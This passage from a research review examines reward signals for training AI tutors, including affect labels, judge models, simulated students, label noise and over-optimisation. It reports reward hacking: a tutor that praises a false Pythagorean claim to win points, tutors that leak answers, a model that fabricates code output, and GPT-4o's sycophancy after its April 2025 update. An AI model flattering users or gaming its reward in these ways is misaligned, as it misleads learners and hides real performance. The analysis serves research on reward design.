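How often observers need to look depends on how long the states last. Zambrano, Ocumpaugh and colleagues, in *The Half-Life of Epistemic Emotions*, estimated this for Crystal Island and compared their results with two earlier studies. A state's half-life is the time after which half of its episodes have ended. If it is h seconds, the share still going after t seconds is 2^(−t/h). The estimates, in seconds, were:

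| State | Crystal Island, observer-based detectors | Crystal Island, self-report detectors | ASSISTments, observer-based detectors | AutoTutor, outside judges | AutoTutor, learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom | 319 | 93 | 173 | 14 | 10 |
| Engaged concentration | 260 | 62 | 231 | 14 | 26 |
| Frustration | 74 | 66 | 69 | 3 | 20 |
| Confusion | 40 | 51 | 29 | 24 | 20 |

The estimates for boredom differ by a factor of more than 30, and much of that difference probably comes from the method. In AutoTutor, people labelled video every 20 seconds and could respond to each change of expression. The Crystal Island detectors used features covering the previous minute of play, so consecutive 20-second clips shared much of their evidence and the detectors' output could change only slowly.

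Confusion is the most consistent of the four, at 20 to 51 seconds. If its half-life is 40 seconds, only about 3% of episodes would last longer than 200 seconds, roughly how long many observers took to return to a student. Observations that far apart can't distinguish brief from prolonged confusion. To use that distinction, a developer would need labels at least every 20 seconds or so.

Even then, the cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary. Under Lee, Rodrigo and colleagues' three-clip rule, about half of episodes with a 40-second half-life would count as prolonged, because an episode reaches the third clip if it lasts another 40 seconds after the first.

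Confusion would also count as prolonged more often in less confident students. According to the observer-based detectors, confusion had a half-life of 57 seconds in students with low confidence in their ability and 38 seconds in those with high confidence. About 62% of the low-confidence group's episodes would be prolonged, compared with 48% of the high-confidence group's. Each group had only 18 students, but if the difference is real, a tutor penalised for prolonged confusion would lose more reward for teaching less confident students, even if it taught both groups equally well.

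Boredom had a half-life of 319 seconds in the observer-based data, so a learner who is already bored has a 96% chance of still being bored 20 seconds later. A "bored" label after a tutor's turn would therefore mostly describe how the learner felt before it. The change in boredom from before the turn to after it would be more informative than the label itself.

### Tutors that respond to affect

Tutors that detect a learner's state and adapt to it offer a more direct test. D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues (2010), in *A Time for Emoting*, built a version of AutoTutor that monitored the conversation and the learner's posture and face for boredom, confusion and frustration. When it detected one, it responded with encouragement and empathy as well as teaching. The researchers compared it with the ordinary AutoTutor over two sessions.

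Learners who knew little about the subject learned more from the supportive tutor, but only in the second session. Those who already knew more did not benefit. Perhaps encouragement is useful only after a learner has struggled for a while, and distracts someone who is doing well. A reward for supportive turns would need to account for how much the learner already knows and how long they have been working, or it would train the tutor to comfort people who don't need it.

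DeFalco and colleagues (2018) tested several kinds of motivational message with military trainees learning battlefield medicine in a simulation. Messages meant to build trainees' confidence in their own ability improved learning when a log-based frustration detector triggered them, but only in one of two studies.

These trials show that affect labels can be useful for deciding when to help, which is different from using them as a reward. The researchers wrote the supportive responses and judged them by how much people learned, so a detector's mistake might lead to unnecessary encouragement but couldn't change the tutor's goal. The 2010 comparison also changed several things at once, and a tutor that gave the same encouragement at random moments might have done as well.

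### What sign a confusion label could carry

Suppose a share q of confused moments ends in understanding, each worth b to the learner, and the rest end in giving up, each costing c. The average value of a confused moment is then

q × b − (1 − q) × c

If giving up does twice as much harm as understanding does good, confusion is good on average only when more than two-thirds of it ends in understanding. No study has measured the benefit of understanding (b) and the harm of giving up (c). The share of confusion that ends in understanding (q) depends on the learner, the problem and, above all, what the tutor does next. Training would change q, so a reward for confusion that had the correct sign at the start could later have the wrong one.

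A single "confused" label should therefore carry no reward or penalty by itself. There is somewhat better evidence for penalizing confusion that lasts a minute or more while the learner keeps making the same kind of error. Requiring both conditions would avoid penalizing the tutor when a learner is quietly working something out. The penalty should still be small, because the findings on prolonged confusion are correlations between students, and weaker students probably stay confused for longer whatever the tutor does.

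A reward for resolving confusion needs evidence that the learner understands, not just that the confusion has ended. In the bracket example, the learner who changed the 7 to 14 may only have followed the tutor's hint. Correctly expanding 3(2x − 5) without help a few minutes later would be much better evidence. Without such a check, the quickest way for a tutor to end a learner's confusion is to give away the answer.

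## How tutor models are rewarded today

A tutor model can easily raise many possible training rewards by giving away the answer, so most reward systems published in 2026 include some defence against this. They differ much more in what else they reward. Most score the tutor's behaviour, and one scores what a simulated student has learned.

### Judges that score a whole conversation

In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a mathematics tutor in conversations with simulated students. A second language model, called the judge, scored each finished conversation on eight dimensions: accuracy, not leaking the answer, completeness, cognitive load, guidance through questions, prompting reflection, adapting to the student, and emotional support.

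The judge also receives a profile of the simulated student, including how attentive and persistent the student is and what they have mastered. It can therefore give a low score to a hint that would suit most students but not this one. However, the score measures the tutor's conduct rather than how the student feels. A tutor earns points for emotional support by keeping an encouraging tone and treating mistakes as chances to learn. The profile is accurate only because the researchers' program created the student, whereas somebody would have to estimate a real learner's profile.

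If the judge decides that the tutor did not finish teaching the problem, all eight scores become zero, even if the conversation was patient and well aimed and stopped only one step early.

To train the tutor, Chang and colleagues run eight conversations about the same problem with the same simulated student. For each conversation, they calculate an advantage on each of eight dimensions and average these into one number that applies to the whole conversation. If a conversation contains one excellent question and one careless hint, training reinforces both equally.

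Without a limit on length, this reward increased the average conversation from about 7 rounds to between 15 and 17. The researchers added a small penalty for extra turns. They round scores to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and each extra turn removes 2% of the difference between the score and the bottom of its band. The band for 0.9 starts at 0.8, so a conversation one turn longer than the shortest would score 0.898 instead of 0.9.

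The penalty can matter much more than that, because the method divides by the standard deviation. If all eight conversations score 0.9 for emotional support and one is a turn longer, that conversation gets an advantage of about −2.6 on emotional support, unless the constant that prevents division by zero is large. When scores tie like this, the emotional support score rewards only brevity. Such ties are probably common, since the untrained tutor already averaged 93 out of 100 on this dimension. With the penalty, conversations fell back to 6.9 rounds, and the scores for guidance and adapting to the student dropped by three to five points.

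Chang and colleagues checked the judge against two experienced teachers, who compared 300 pairs of conversations. The judge's choice matched the teachers' in 82.0% of pairs overall, 69.3% of close pairs and 94.3% of clear ones. In a separate blind comparison, teachers preferred the trained tutor to the untrained version in 64% of pairs and the reverse in 31%. They preferred GPT-5.1 to the trained tutor by 52% to 38%.

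The tutor's average score from an outside model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rose from 69.1 to 84.2. The increase is weaker evidence than the teachers' preferences, because the researchers trained their judge on 803,000 examples scored by Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier model in the same series.

Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026), in *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, tried a simpler version in a small experiment. A language model scored each conversation, giving one point for each of five qualities: managing cognitive load, inspiring active learning, deepening reflection, stimulating curiosity and adapting to the learner. The learner was simulated, so the point for stimulating curiosity reflected how stimulating the transcript looked rather than any effect on a real learner.

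The tutor learned to exploit the reward by opening almost every turn with the same few phrases of praise. When the simulated student claimed that the Pythagorean theorem gives the perimeter of any triangle from two sides, the tutor called this a great insight. Tio and colleagues decided not to use the model.

They also warn that tutors trained to encourage students may confirm wrong answers, but their counts don't show that training made this worse. Another language model flagged 40 such errors in about 148,000 words from the trained tutor, or 0.27 per thousand words. The untrained model's rate was 1.47 per thousand, but that comes from a single error in 679 words.

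### Scores for a single turn

*Beyond Direct Answering* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that comes closest to rewarding engagement turn by turn. The work began with logs of 10,512 questions, mostly about science, that Chinese children aged 8 to 12 had asked on a platform. The engagement score detects surface features of a tutor's turn that correlated with follow-up messages from the children. These features include rhetorical questions, analogies, superlatives and openings that invite a guess.

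The children's behaviour influenced the choice of features, but the score depends only on the tutor's wording, so a rhetorical question earns the same score whether or not the child is interested. The correlation may also reflect the topic. If children ask more follow-up questions about black holes than about soap, and answers about black holes contain more superlatives, superlatives will seem engaging.

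The full reward for a turn is

0.4 × cognitive lift + 0.4 × engagement − 0.2 × directness

Cognitive lift measures how much more demanding the tutor's turn is than the child's message. It is the difference between their levels on a six-level scale from remembering to creating, divided by 5. Directness is the share of the topic's key terms that the tutor gives away. Raising the demand by one level adds 0.08 to the reward, and so does adding enough surface cues to raise the engagement score by 0.2.

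Wang and colleagues tested the tutors on 30 questions with a simulated child. A tutor succeeded if the child stated the target concept without the tutor using any of its key terms:

| Version of the tutor | Successes out of 30 | Conversations with leaked terms |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 9 | 9 |
| Trained on example dialogues | 15 | 8 |
| Then rewarded, with the directness penalty | 13 | 7 |
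| Then rewarded, without the directness penalty | 19 | 4 |

The improvement from 9 to 19 is probably real, but the part attributed to the reward, from 15 to 19, could easily be chance. The researchers never trained a version without the engagement term, so the results don't show whether that term helped. They also report no comparison between the engagement scores and people's judgments.

*Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova and Kochmar, 2026) started from human judgments. Four annotators with at least a master's degree in computer science or language processing compared pairs of tutor responses to the same mathematical mistake. They agreed on an order of priorities that starts with factual correctness, followed by identifying the mistake and guiding the student step by step, and doesn't include an encouraging tone.

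The reward model gives each response a score, and the difference between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer the first:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(first score − second score))

If one response scores 1.2 and another 0.2, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is 73%.

The annotators reached a kappa of 0.72 on the pairs they all judged and 0.62 on the pairs that were close in quality. The five experts who labelled confusion in recordings of students reached only about 0.35. The tasks are too different to compare exactly, but people may agree more easily on whether a tutor's response is good than on what a learner is feeling.

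The best model chose the same response as people in 74% of 414 pairs. That figure may be slightly too high, because it is the best result from several combinations of training data, which scored between 67% and 74% on the same test pairs. The researchers have not yet used the model to train a tutor.

### Learning gain as a reward

In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) reward a tutor for what a simulated student can do after the tutoring. Their system, EDUARDO, uses an ordinary language model with fixed weights as the student. The student was not told to act confused, so its mistakes are real.

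Before the lesson, the student attempts a variant of the problem 16 times. The tutor then teaches the original problem, and the student attempts the variant another 16 times, seeing its own messages but not the tutor's. The reward is based on the same normalized gain as in the Crystal Island study, so a student that goes from 4 correct attempts to 8 has gained 4 out of a possible 12, or 0.33.

Hiding the tutor's words changes which turns are rewarded. In the bracket example, the student's notes would contain "both" but not the question it answered. Those notes wouldn't help much with the next problem. A tutor that got the student to write out why the 2 multiplies both terms would get a higher reward. After training, the 27-billion-parameter tutor's requests for justification rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of its moves.

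Rewarding the gain alone did not stop the tutor from giving away solutions. Macina and colleagues therefore also required that everything the tutor states be correct and that it not give away the solution. Another language model checks both conditions, and if a conversation fails either one, the tutor gets a penalty instead of the gain. In a smaller version of the tutor, removing these conditions raised the share of conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution from 31% to 61%, while the gain barely changed, from 0.25 to 0.23.

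The gain is also a poor way to rank tutors. Competent tutors scored between 0.19 and 0.29, while two that gave away the answer in 83% and 93% of conversations scored 0.13 and 0.14. Much of the gain seems to come from the student trying the problem again.

This reward gave no credit for some useful behaviour. Affirmations made up 1.7% of the tutor's moves before training and 2.0% afterwards. Macina and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which neither favours nor penalises social and emotional moves, and note that the simulated student lacks a human learner's affective states. The tutor stopped assigning independent work, because the benefits appear over several problems and each training conversation covers only one.

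Macina and colleagues also used a reward model from the MathTutorBench benchmark to compare the 27-billion-parameter tutor's replies with those of human teachers. On MathDial, a set of dialogues in which a language model played the student, the tutor's reply won 89% of the time, up from 82% before training. On dialogues with real students from the online platform Eedi, its win rate fell from 84% to 82%. An earlier MathTutorBench reward model agreed with people on 69% of Petukhova and Kochmar's pairs. When Chang and colleagues tested the MathTutorBench model on whole conversations, it agreed with teachers 50.7% of the time, about chance, though it was built to score single replies.

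The five rewards compare as follows:

| Reward | What produces the score | What gets a score | What it measures | Check against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Trained judge model | Conversation | Tutor's conduct, given the student's state | 82% agreement with teachers |
| Tio and colleagues | General language model | Conversation | Tutor's conduct | Informal reading of transcripts |
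| Wang and colleagues | Cue detector and language model | Turn | Tutor's wording | None reported |
| Petukhova and Kochmar | Model trained on preferences | Turn | Tutor's conduct | 74% agreement with annotators |
| Macina and colleagues | Tests of a simulated student, plus two conditions | Conversation | Student's answers | No test with human learners |

### How closely simulated students resemble real ones

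All four trained tutors learned from simulated students or were tested on them, and none of the studies measured learning in real students. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, by Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), is the most direct test of whether such students are realistic. The researchers took real mathematics tutoring chats from Eedi, had language models write the student's next message, and compared it with what the real student wrote.

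| Student's next message | GPT-4.1 with instructions | Small model trained on real dialogues | GPT-4.1 with a summary of the real dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of message | 50% | 68% | 51% |
| Same correctness | 59% | 58% | 68% |
| Same mistake, when the student made one | 2% | 5% | 19% |

Nobody knows how high these figures could go, since a real student might also answer differently on another day. But a model that almost never makes the student's mistake gives a tutor little practice at correcting it. The simulated students that worked from instructions also answered correctly too often and wrote too much. Real students averaged about four words per message, while a simulated version that was given an example dialogue averaged 11.

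Scarlatos and colleagues did not measure affect, and note that the students' messages contained very few signs of it.

Chang and colleagues' simulated student did well on an easier test. Experts saw a real student's reply and a simulated one to the same tutoring conversation, and picked out the real one 61.8% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This is consistent with experts telling the difference in roughly a quarter of cases and guessing in the rest. But when real replies are only a few words long, there is often little to distinguish them from simulated ones. A simulated reply can also look like a student's without being what that particular student would have written.

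The same study shows why simulated confusion would be a risky reward. A language model labelled the behaviour of three simulated students, two of them from earlier projects, on the same 500 problems:

| Share of student turns showing | MathDial student | SocraticLM student | Chang and colleagues' student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty or confusion | 51.8% | 10.4% | 47.6% |
| Frustration or disengagement | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% |
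| Positive engagement | 5.1% | 3.2% | 0.5% |

Confusion was five times as common in one simulated student as in another. A developer who rewarded a tutor for reducing confusion would get very different training signals depending on which student they chose, and two of the three would never show frustration. Chang and colleagues' tutor improved by 11 to 15 points with all three students. This suggests that the improvement did not depend on particular features of one simulator, but it doesn't show that the improvement would carry over to people.

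Wang and colleagues compared each message from their simulated child with the most similar real follow-up to the same question. The average similarity was 0.449, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. They didn't report how similar two real children's messages are, so it is hard to say whether 0.449 is good.

Simulated students can help find obvious failures, such as a tutor that gives away answers, but they are much less suitable for measuring engagement. In the main system built by Tio and colleagues, for example, a student's chance of answering correctly rises linearly with practice once the prerequisites are met. Because this simulated student can't get bored, a tutor trained with it wouldn't learn to avoid boring students.

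### Rewards based on real learners

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a tutor trained with a turn-level reward based on human labels of real learners' engagement or confusion. Several systems meet some of these criteria.

The nearest precedent is a robot that helped children learn words in a second language, described in *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills* (Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues, 2016). Software, rather than human labelers, estimated each child's engagement and valence from the face, and the researchers combined the two into a reward. Children whose robot used this reward to adapt its feedback showed a significant increase in valence compared with children whose robot did not. Valence was part of the reward, so this increase doesn't show that the children learned more. The robot also chose among motivational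 strategies instead of writing its own turns.

Other systems use estimates of a learner's state to choose the next activity. The controller in *SensEmo* (2024) uses smartwatch data to classify students as bored, satisfied, curious or confused, and adjusts the difficulty and pace of lessons to keep them curious. *A Personalized and Adaptive Intelligent Tutoring System for Psychomotor Learning* (2026) describes a tutor for motor skills whose rewards are based on predicted self-confidence and workload. The tutor's designers checked the predictions against learners' own reports but wrote the rewards by hand.

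*Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* (2026) instead uses engagement to discount the future rewards of a tutor that recommends exercises. The discount depends on the estimated probability that the learner will stay engaged. If that probability is 0.9 at each step, a reward two steps away keeps 81% of its value, compared with 25% if it is 0.5. This gives the tutor an incentive to keep learners from leaving, but no direct reward for making them look engaged.

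The largest project, the practice system described in *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025), used no engagement labels. The researchers wanted to promote both knowledge and engagement but considered both unobservable. Their reward combines whether a student succeeds when retrying a question with how well the student does in the rest of the session.

A more promising signal for single turns is whether learners use what the tutor tells them. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) examines whether programming students applied each piece of a tutor's feedback in their next version of the code, and whether they applied it correctly. Two people labelled 20 interactions and reached kappas of 0.89 and 0.80. This is far higher than the agreement observers have reached on confusion, though the sample is small. The study used the labels to evaluate tutors, not to train them.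 The labels also miss learners who think hard about a hint and then reject it.

Developers also need to check what "engagement" means in a dataset before they reuse it. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), a tutor shows good engagement by addressing the student's specific confusion and following the student's approach. A reward model trained on those ratings would score the tutor's behavior, even though the word "engagement" suggests the learner's state.

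### Matching a label to a turn

A developer who wanted to use observers' labels would first have to decide which tutor message each label belongs to. Suppose the tutor sends messages at seconds 2 and 14 of a 20-second observation, and the observer codes the learner as confused. Either message could have caused the confusion, or it could have come from something earlier. If confusion has a half-life of 40 seconds, about 70% of learners who were already confused when a message appeared would still be confused 20 seconds later.

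The simplest solution is to start each observation when a tutor's turn appears on the screen, code the learner's state just before and just after, and use the change in state as the reward, discarding the observation if another turn arrives too soon. This would roughly double the observer's work and discard many of the fastest exchanges. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an earlier robot study that similarly rewarded the change in valence from before to after an empathic response.

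Another approach takes a result for the whole session and divides it among the turns, but many divisions fit equally well. If a three-turn session is rated 6, each turn could be worth 2, or the second could be worth 6 and the others nothing.

*Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (2024) uses the listener's facial expressions to choose between such divisions in ordinary conversation. Turn rewards derived only from session ratings were almost the same whether or not the listener's face was positive. Rewards derived only from facial expressions performed significantly worse than those from session ratings, so the researchers combined the two. For a tutor, the session result could be a delayed test, and engagement labels could help decide which turns get the credit. Mistakes in the labels would then shift credit between turns but couldn't raise the total.

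### Separating the tutor from the task

Tutors don't choose their turns at random. They give more hints on hard problems, and hard problems also cause more confusion. Suppose 100 hints and 100 questions were followed by confusion at these rates:

| | Hints | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Hard problems | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| All problems | 33 of 100 (33%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

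Hints lead to less confusion than questions on both easy and hard problems, but when all the problems are counted together, hints seem to lead to almost twice as much. A reward model trained on these labels without information about difficulty would teach the tutor to avoid hints.

One remedy is to subtract the average confusion rate for each kind of problem. Confusion follows 42% of turns on hard problems, so hints come out 2 points better than average and questions 8 points worse. A reward model given the whole conversation might learn this adjustment. But it couldn't adjust for anything missing from the text, such as a puzzled look that led a human tutor to give a hint.

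Randomisation avoids that problem. At selected moments, the system would randomly choose between two reasonable turns, and observers who didn't know which one the learner received would label the result. To reliably detect a difference between 40% and 50%, a developer would need about 390 labelled turns of each kind if the labels were perfect, and about 1,100 if one observer labelled each turn and was as unreliable as the experts who labelled confusion. Both numbers would be higher if the same learner contributed several turns.

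### Turns without a label

Most turns would still have no label, because the observer was watching someone else, the camera lost the face or the learner's state was unclear. A developer could use a language model to fill the gaps. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) does this for general conversation by giving a language model the transcript, one rating for the session and, optionally, descriptions of gaze, pitch and facial expression. The model then infers a reward for each turn. People rated the resulting conversations more highly than those from earlier methods, but conversations that people rate highly don't necessarily teach well.

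Filling in missing labels can also change what a label means. *WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on how real users respond to a chatbot. Its instructions reserve the label "positive engagement" for messages that build on the answer and show clear positive emotion. But if a user writes only "Okay, next question", the labelling model may assess the chatbot's answer instead and give a good answer the same label. The label then covers both excited users and indifferent users who received a good answer.

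Keeping unlabelled turns separate would be safer. If observers label half of the turns that talkative learners receive but only a quarter of those that quiet learners receive, the developer can give each label for a quiet learner twice the weight. This works only if observers label at least some turns of every kind. Weighting can't replace the missing information for moments that observers consistently mark "?", so the developer should switch off the engagement reward there and train the tutor on other things, such as whether its mathematics is correct.

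## What label error does when a tutor is trained on it

Even labeled turns will often have the wrong label. The harm depends less on how often raters are wrong than on whether their mistakes are related to what the tutor did.

### Errors that average out

Suppose a tutor can teach in two styles. Learners are engaged after 60% of turns in style A and 50% of turns in style B. Suppose also that raters' mistakes are pure chance, so that any label flips with probability e, whatever the tutor did. If a style engages learners a share p of the time, its expected score is

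p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e = e + (1 − 2e) × p

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, derive the same formula for rewards with random errors. As long as e is below one half, the style with the higher p also has the higher expected score. The gap between the styles shrinks, though, so a developer needs more labels to see it. The last column shows how many labelled turns of each style would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

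| Chance that a label flips | Score of A | Score of B | Labelled turns needed per style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 390 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.50 | 1,100 |
| 30% | 0.54 | 0.50 | 2,400 |
| 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 9,800 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | No number is enough |

The 20% row is fairly realistic. If learners are engaged half the time and random flips cause all the disagreement between two raters, their kappa is (1 − 2e)², where e is the chance that a rater flips a label. AutoTutor's trained judges reached a kappa of 0.31 at fixed stops, which under these assumptions means an e of about 0.22. At that rate, the developer would need roughly three times as many labels as with perfect raters, which is expensive but possible.

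If the reward model learns these averages correctly, the smaller gap does no harm. In the bracket example, the four candidate turns scored 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. With 20% of labels flipped at random, they would score 0.68, 0.56, 0.50 and 0.38. But the training method subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, so the advantages are identical. In practice, the reward model has to estimate the averages from limited data, and it will overrate some turns and underrate others.

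### Errors that depend on the tutor

Now suppose that raters catch 90% of engaged moments but also label 20% of the other moments engaged. The two kinds of error have different rates, but those rates are the same for both styles. A scores 0.62 and B scores 0.55, so A still correctly ranks above B.

Style B might consist of telling learners what to type. In the bracket example, the tutor would say "change the 7 to 14", and the learner would do it without wondering why. A rater sees a quiet learner who is working steadily. If raters mistake this quiet compliance for engagement in half of style B's disengaged moments, B wins:

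| Out of 100 moments | Style A | Style B, same error rates as A | Style B, compliance fools raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged, and labelled engaged | 54 | 45 | 45 |
| Not engaged, but labelled engaged | 8 | 10 | 25 |
| Score | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

A smaller error is enough to make the styles tie. This happens when raters mislabel 34% of style B's disengaged moments and 20% of style A's.

In the last column, raters still label 70% of style B's moments and 86% of style A's correctly, which gives them an overall accuracy of 78%. Raters who made only random errors would still rank A first even if their accuracy were just 60%. A developer who knew only the raters' overall accuracy would therefore choose the worse set of labels.

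Collecting more labels makes this kind of error worse. With 100 labels per style, B would come out ahead about 88% of the time, and with 1,000, almost every time. Kappa may not reveal the problem, because two raters who both mistake compliance for engagement agree. Some labelling rules require the mistake. In the dataset of heart patients, a patient who was calm and on task always counted as engaged.

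For confusion there is a further difficulty, which is that even correct labels don't settle whether the tutor deserves a reward or a penalty.

### What extra raters add

Averaging several raters' labels reduces the error from mistakes they make independently. If kappa is treated as a rough stand-in for correlation, and each of five judges has a kappa of 0.31, the Spearman–Brown formula puts the reliability of their average at about 0.69.

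Agreement with the learner improves much less. At the fixed stops in the study by Graesser and colleagues, the two trained judges matched learners' own reports with kappas of 0.11 and 0.13, or about 0.12. The average of k such judges would correlate with self-report at

0.12 × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.31))

| Judges per moment | Reliability of their average | Correlation with self-report |
|---|---|---|
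| 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Averaging labels from an unlimited number of judges would remove all the random error on the observers' side, but the average would still share only about 5% of its variation with the learners' reports. Those reports contain errors too, so the weak agreement doesn't prove that the judges are wrong. If the learners' reports had a reliability of 0.5, for example, removing the random error from both sides would raise the correlation to only about 0.30.

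Graesser and colleagues suggest that learners may judge some emotions better and experts may judge others better, and that a score combining both judgments might be the easiest to defend. A combined score would reduce mistakes that only one group makes, but learners would have to keep stopping to report their emotions, and the developer would have to decide how much weight to give each group.

AI judges are cheap enough to use in large numbers, but their mistakes overlap. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and cites one in which nine leading AI judges together were worth only about two independent votes. If every pair of judges has equally correlated errors, the correlation is about 0.44, and even an unlimited panel would be worth only about 2.3 votes.

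### Experiments with wrong rewards

Most experiments on this question train models on mathematics or programming, where researchers can start with a correct reward and add errors to it. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out when a model should still learn despite such errors. They define J as the share of good answers that get a reward minus the share of bad answers that do. If J is above zero, the errors only slow the model's learning. At zero the model drifts, and below zero it gets worse. Their experiments with a small model that writes Python code showed the predicted change at zero.

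The theory assumes that all bad answers are equally likely to be rewarded, and quiet compliance breaks this assumption. A J above zero, which any reasonable rater of engagement has, is therefore not enough to ensure that the reward favours the better style. In the two-style example, J is 0.7 for style A and 0.4 for style B even when compliance fools the raters, but the reward still favours B.

Plesner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 programming problems and randomly reversed some of the test results. When they reversed the results for all of the model's answers to a problem together, scores late in training stayed within 1 percentage point of normal with up to 20% reversed and within about 2 points with 30% reversed. At 40%, the model did clearly worse. These are averages of a few runs, and the true loss at 20% could be as large as 2.9 points.

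Reversing the results of single answers seems to do more damage than reversing those of whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 with single answers reversed, 0.891 with whole groups reversed, and 0.900 without errors. Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every advantage in it, but the group is internally consistent, so the correct groups outweigh it. A single reversal changes which answers in a group look better than others. Mistakes about a tutor's turns would more often be single reversals, since a rater is unlikely to get every possible turn at a given moment backwards.

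In the same study, the choice of AI judge affected scores more than these random errors did, even at rates up to 30%. When an AI judge replaced the tests, scores peaked at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. The untrained model scored 0.487. The result for each judge comes from a single run, and the two judges may differ in the kinds of errors they make as well as how often they make them.

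Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute earlier claims that models can learn almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones. They found that some of the supposedly wrong answers in the training data were correct. After they removed those answers, models trained on the rest did 8–10% worse on mathematics than models trained on clean data. They also tested real mistakes by human annotators in a task that turns questions into database queries. Those mistakes lowered accuracy by 5–12%, and training methods designed to cope with noise didn't help.

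These results are compatible with those of Plesner and colleagues. As Gupta and Joshi point out, Plesner and colleagues studied random reversals, while these results concern wrong answers that follow the model's own mistakes. Plesner and colleagues also drew new reversals each time a problem came up, whereas a wrong reference answer stays wrong throughout training. Many of the mistakes human raters make about engagement probably persist in the same way.

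The clearest comparison of random and systematic error is by Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models to add and subtract decimals and introduced different errors into the reward:

- When the reward wrongly rejected or accepted answers at random, training took longer but ended at about the same level.
- When it rejected correct answers written in a certain format, the model learned to avoid the format and then caught up.
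- When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model began its answers with the word and stopped improving too early.
- When it accepted any answer containing "python", the model wrote Python-like code and made up the output. Its accuracy fell almost to zero.

The effect of the last two kinds of error depended on how often the model already produced the rewarded behaviour and whether that behaviour usually came with correct answers. Rewarding the word "Certainly" did not harm the model's arithmetic, but rewarding fake code led the model to write fake code instead of doing the arithmetic. The overall error rate did not predict the harm well. In another test, the reward accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. Accepting only wrong answers on one side of the right one reduced the number of mistakes at the start but made the final result worse, apparently because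 the model learned to aim too high or too low.

By analogy, if raters overrate warm praise, a tutor trained on their labels might stop improving, because praise is common and mostly harmless. The tutor could get worse at teaching if they overrate giving answers away, because the answer replaces the learner's own work. Wang and colleagues' reward for rhetorical questions and superlatives is especially easy to exploit, since the tutor can produce these at will.

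Process reward models can fail in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe one study in which rephrasing the answers removed 43% of the improvement in such a model's scores, which means much of the improvement had been in wording. In another study they describe, a model trained on a process reward model's scores fell from 71% to 31% on school mathematics problems.

None of these experiments involved teaching. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used models from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics. The distinction between random and exploitable errors should apply to tutoring because it follows from the arithmetic, but the percentages may not.

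### Training past what the labels support

Random label errors can also become systematic. If the reward model has seen only a few turns of some kind and raters happened to score them too highly, it will overrate that kind of turn every time, and the tutor will learn to produce more of them. The reward model's scores then keep rising while true quality levels off or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

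Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much training a given number of labels can support. They consider labels that compare two responses, and find that the largest achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

Here M is the number of comparisons, and K measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point. More training helps while K is smaller than log M. Beyond that point, it mostly fits the model to the reward model's mistakes.

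Because of the logarithm, extra labels help only a little. Doubling the comparisons from 10,000 to 20,000 raises √(log M) by about 4%, and going from 600 to 300,000 raises it by about 40%. A developer with few labels therefore has to keep the tutor close to its starting version, and buying more labels relaxes that limit slowly.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a large model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its choices. The reward models then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to each new prompt. The predicted trend fitted the results well, even after random noise had changed 33.6% of the labels.

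The simulated rater was most likely to make mistakes when two responses were almost equally good, where a mistake does little harm, and its mistakes didn't depend on the style of the response. A human rater who favours compliant learners makes a different kind of mistake, which the formula doesn't cover, so the simulation doesn't show that a third of engagement labels can safely be wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

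The best-documented case of a deployed model going wrong after training on momentary approval is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company finished releasing the update on 25 April and found that the model had become sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

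Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

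The ratings may not have been the only cause. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and also mentioned changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations. It published no experiment that separated the effects.

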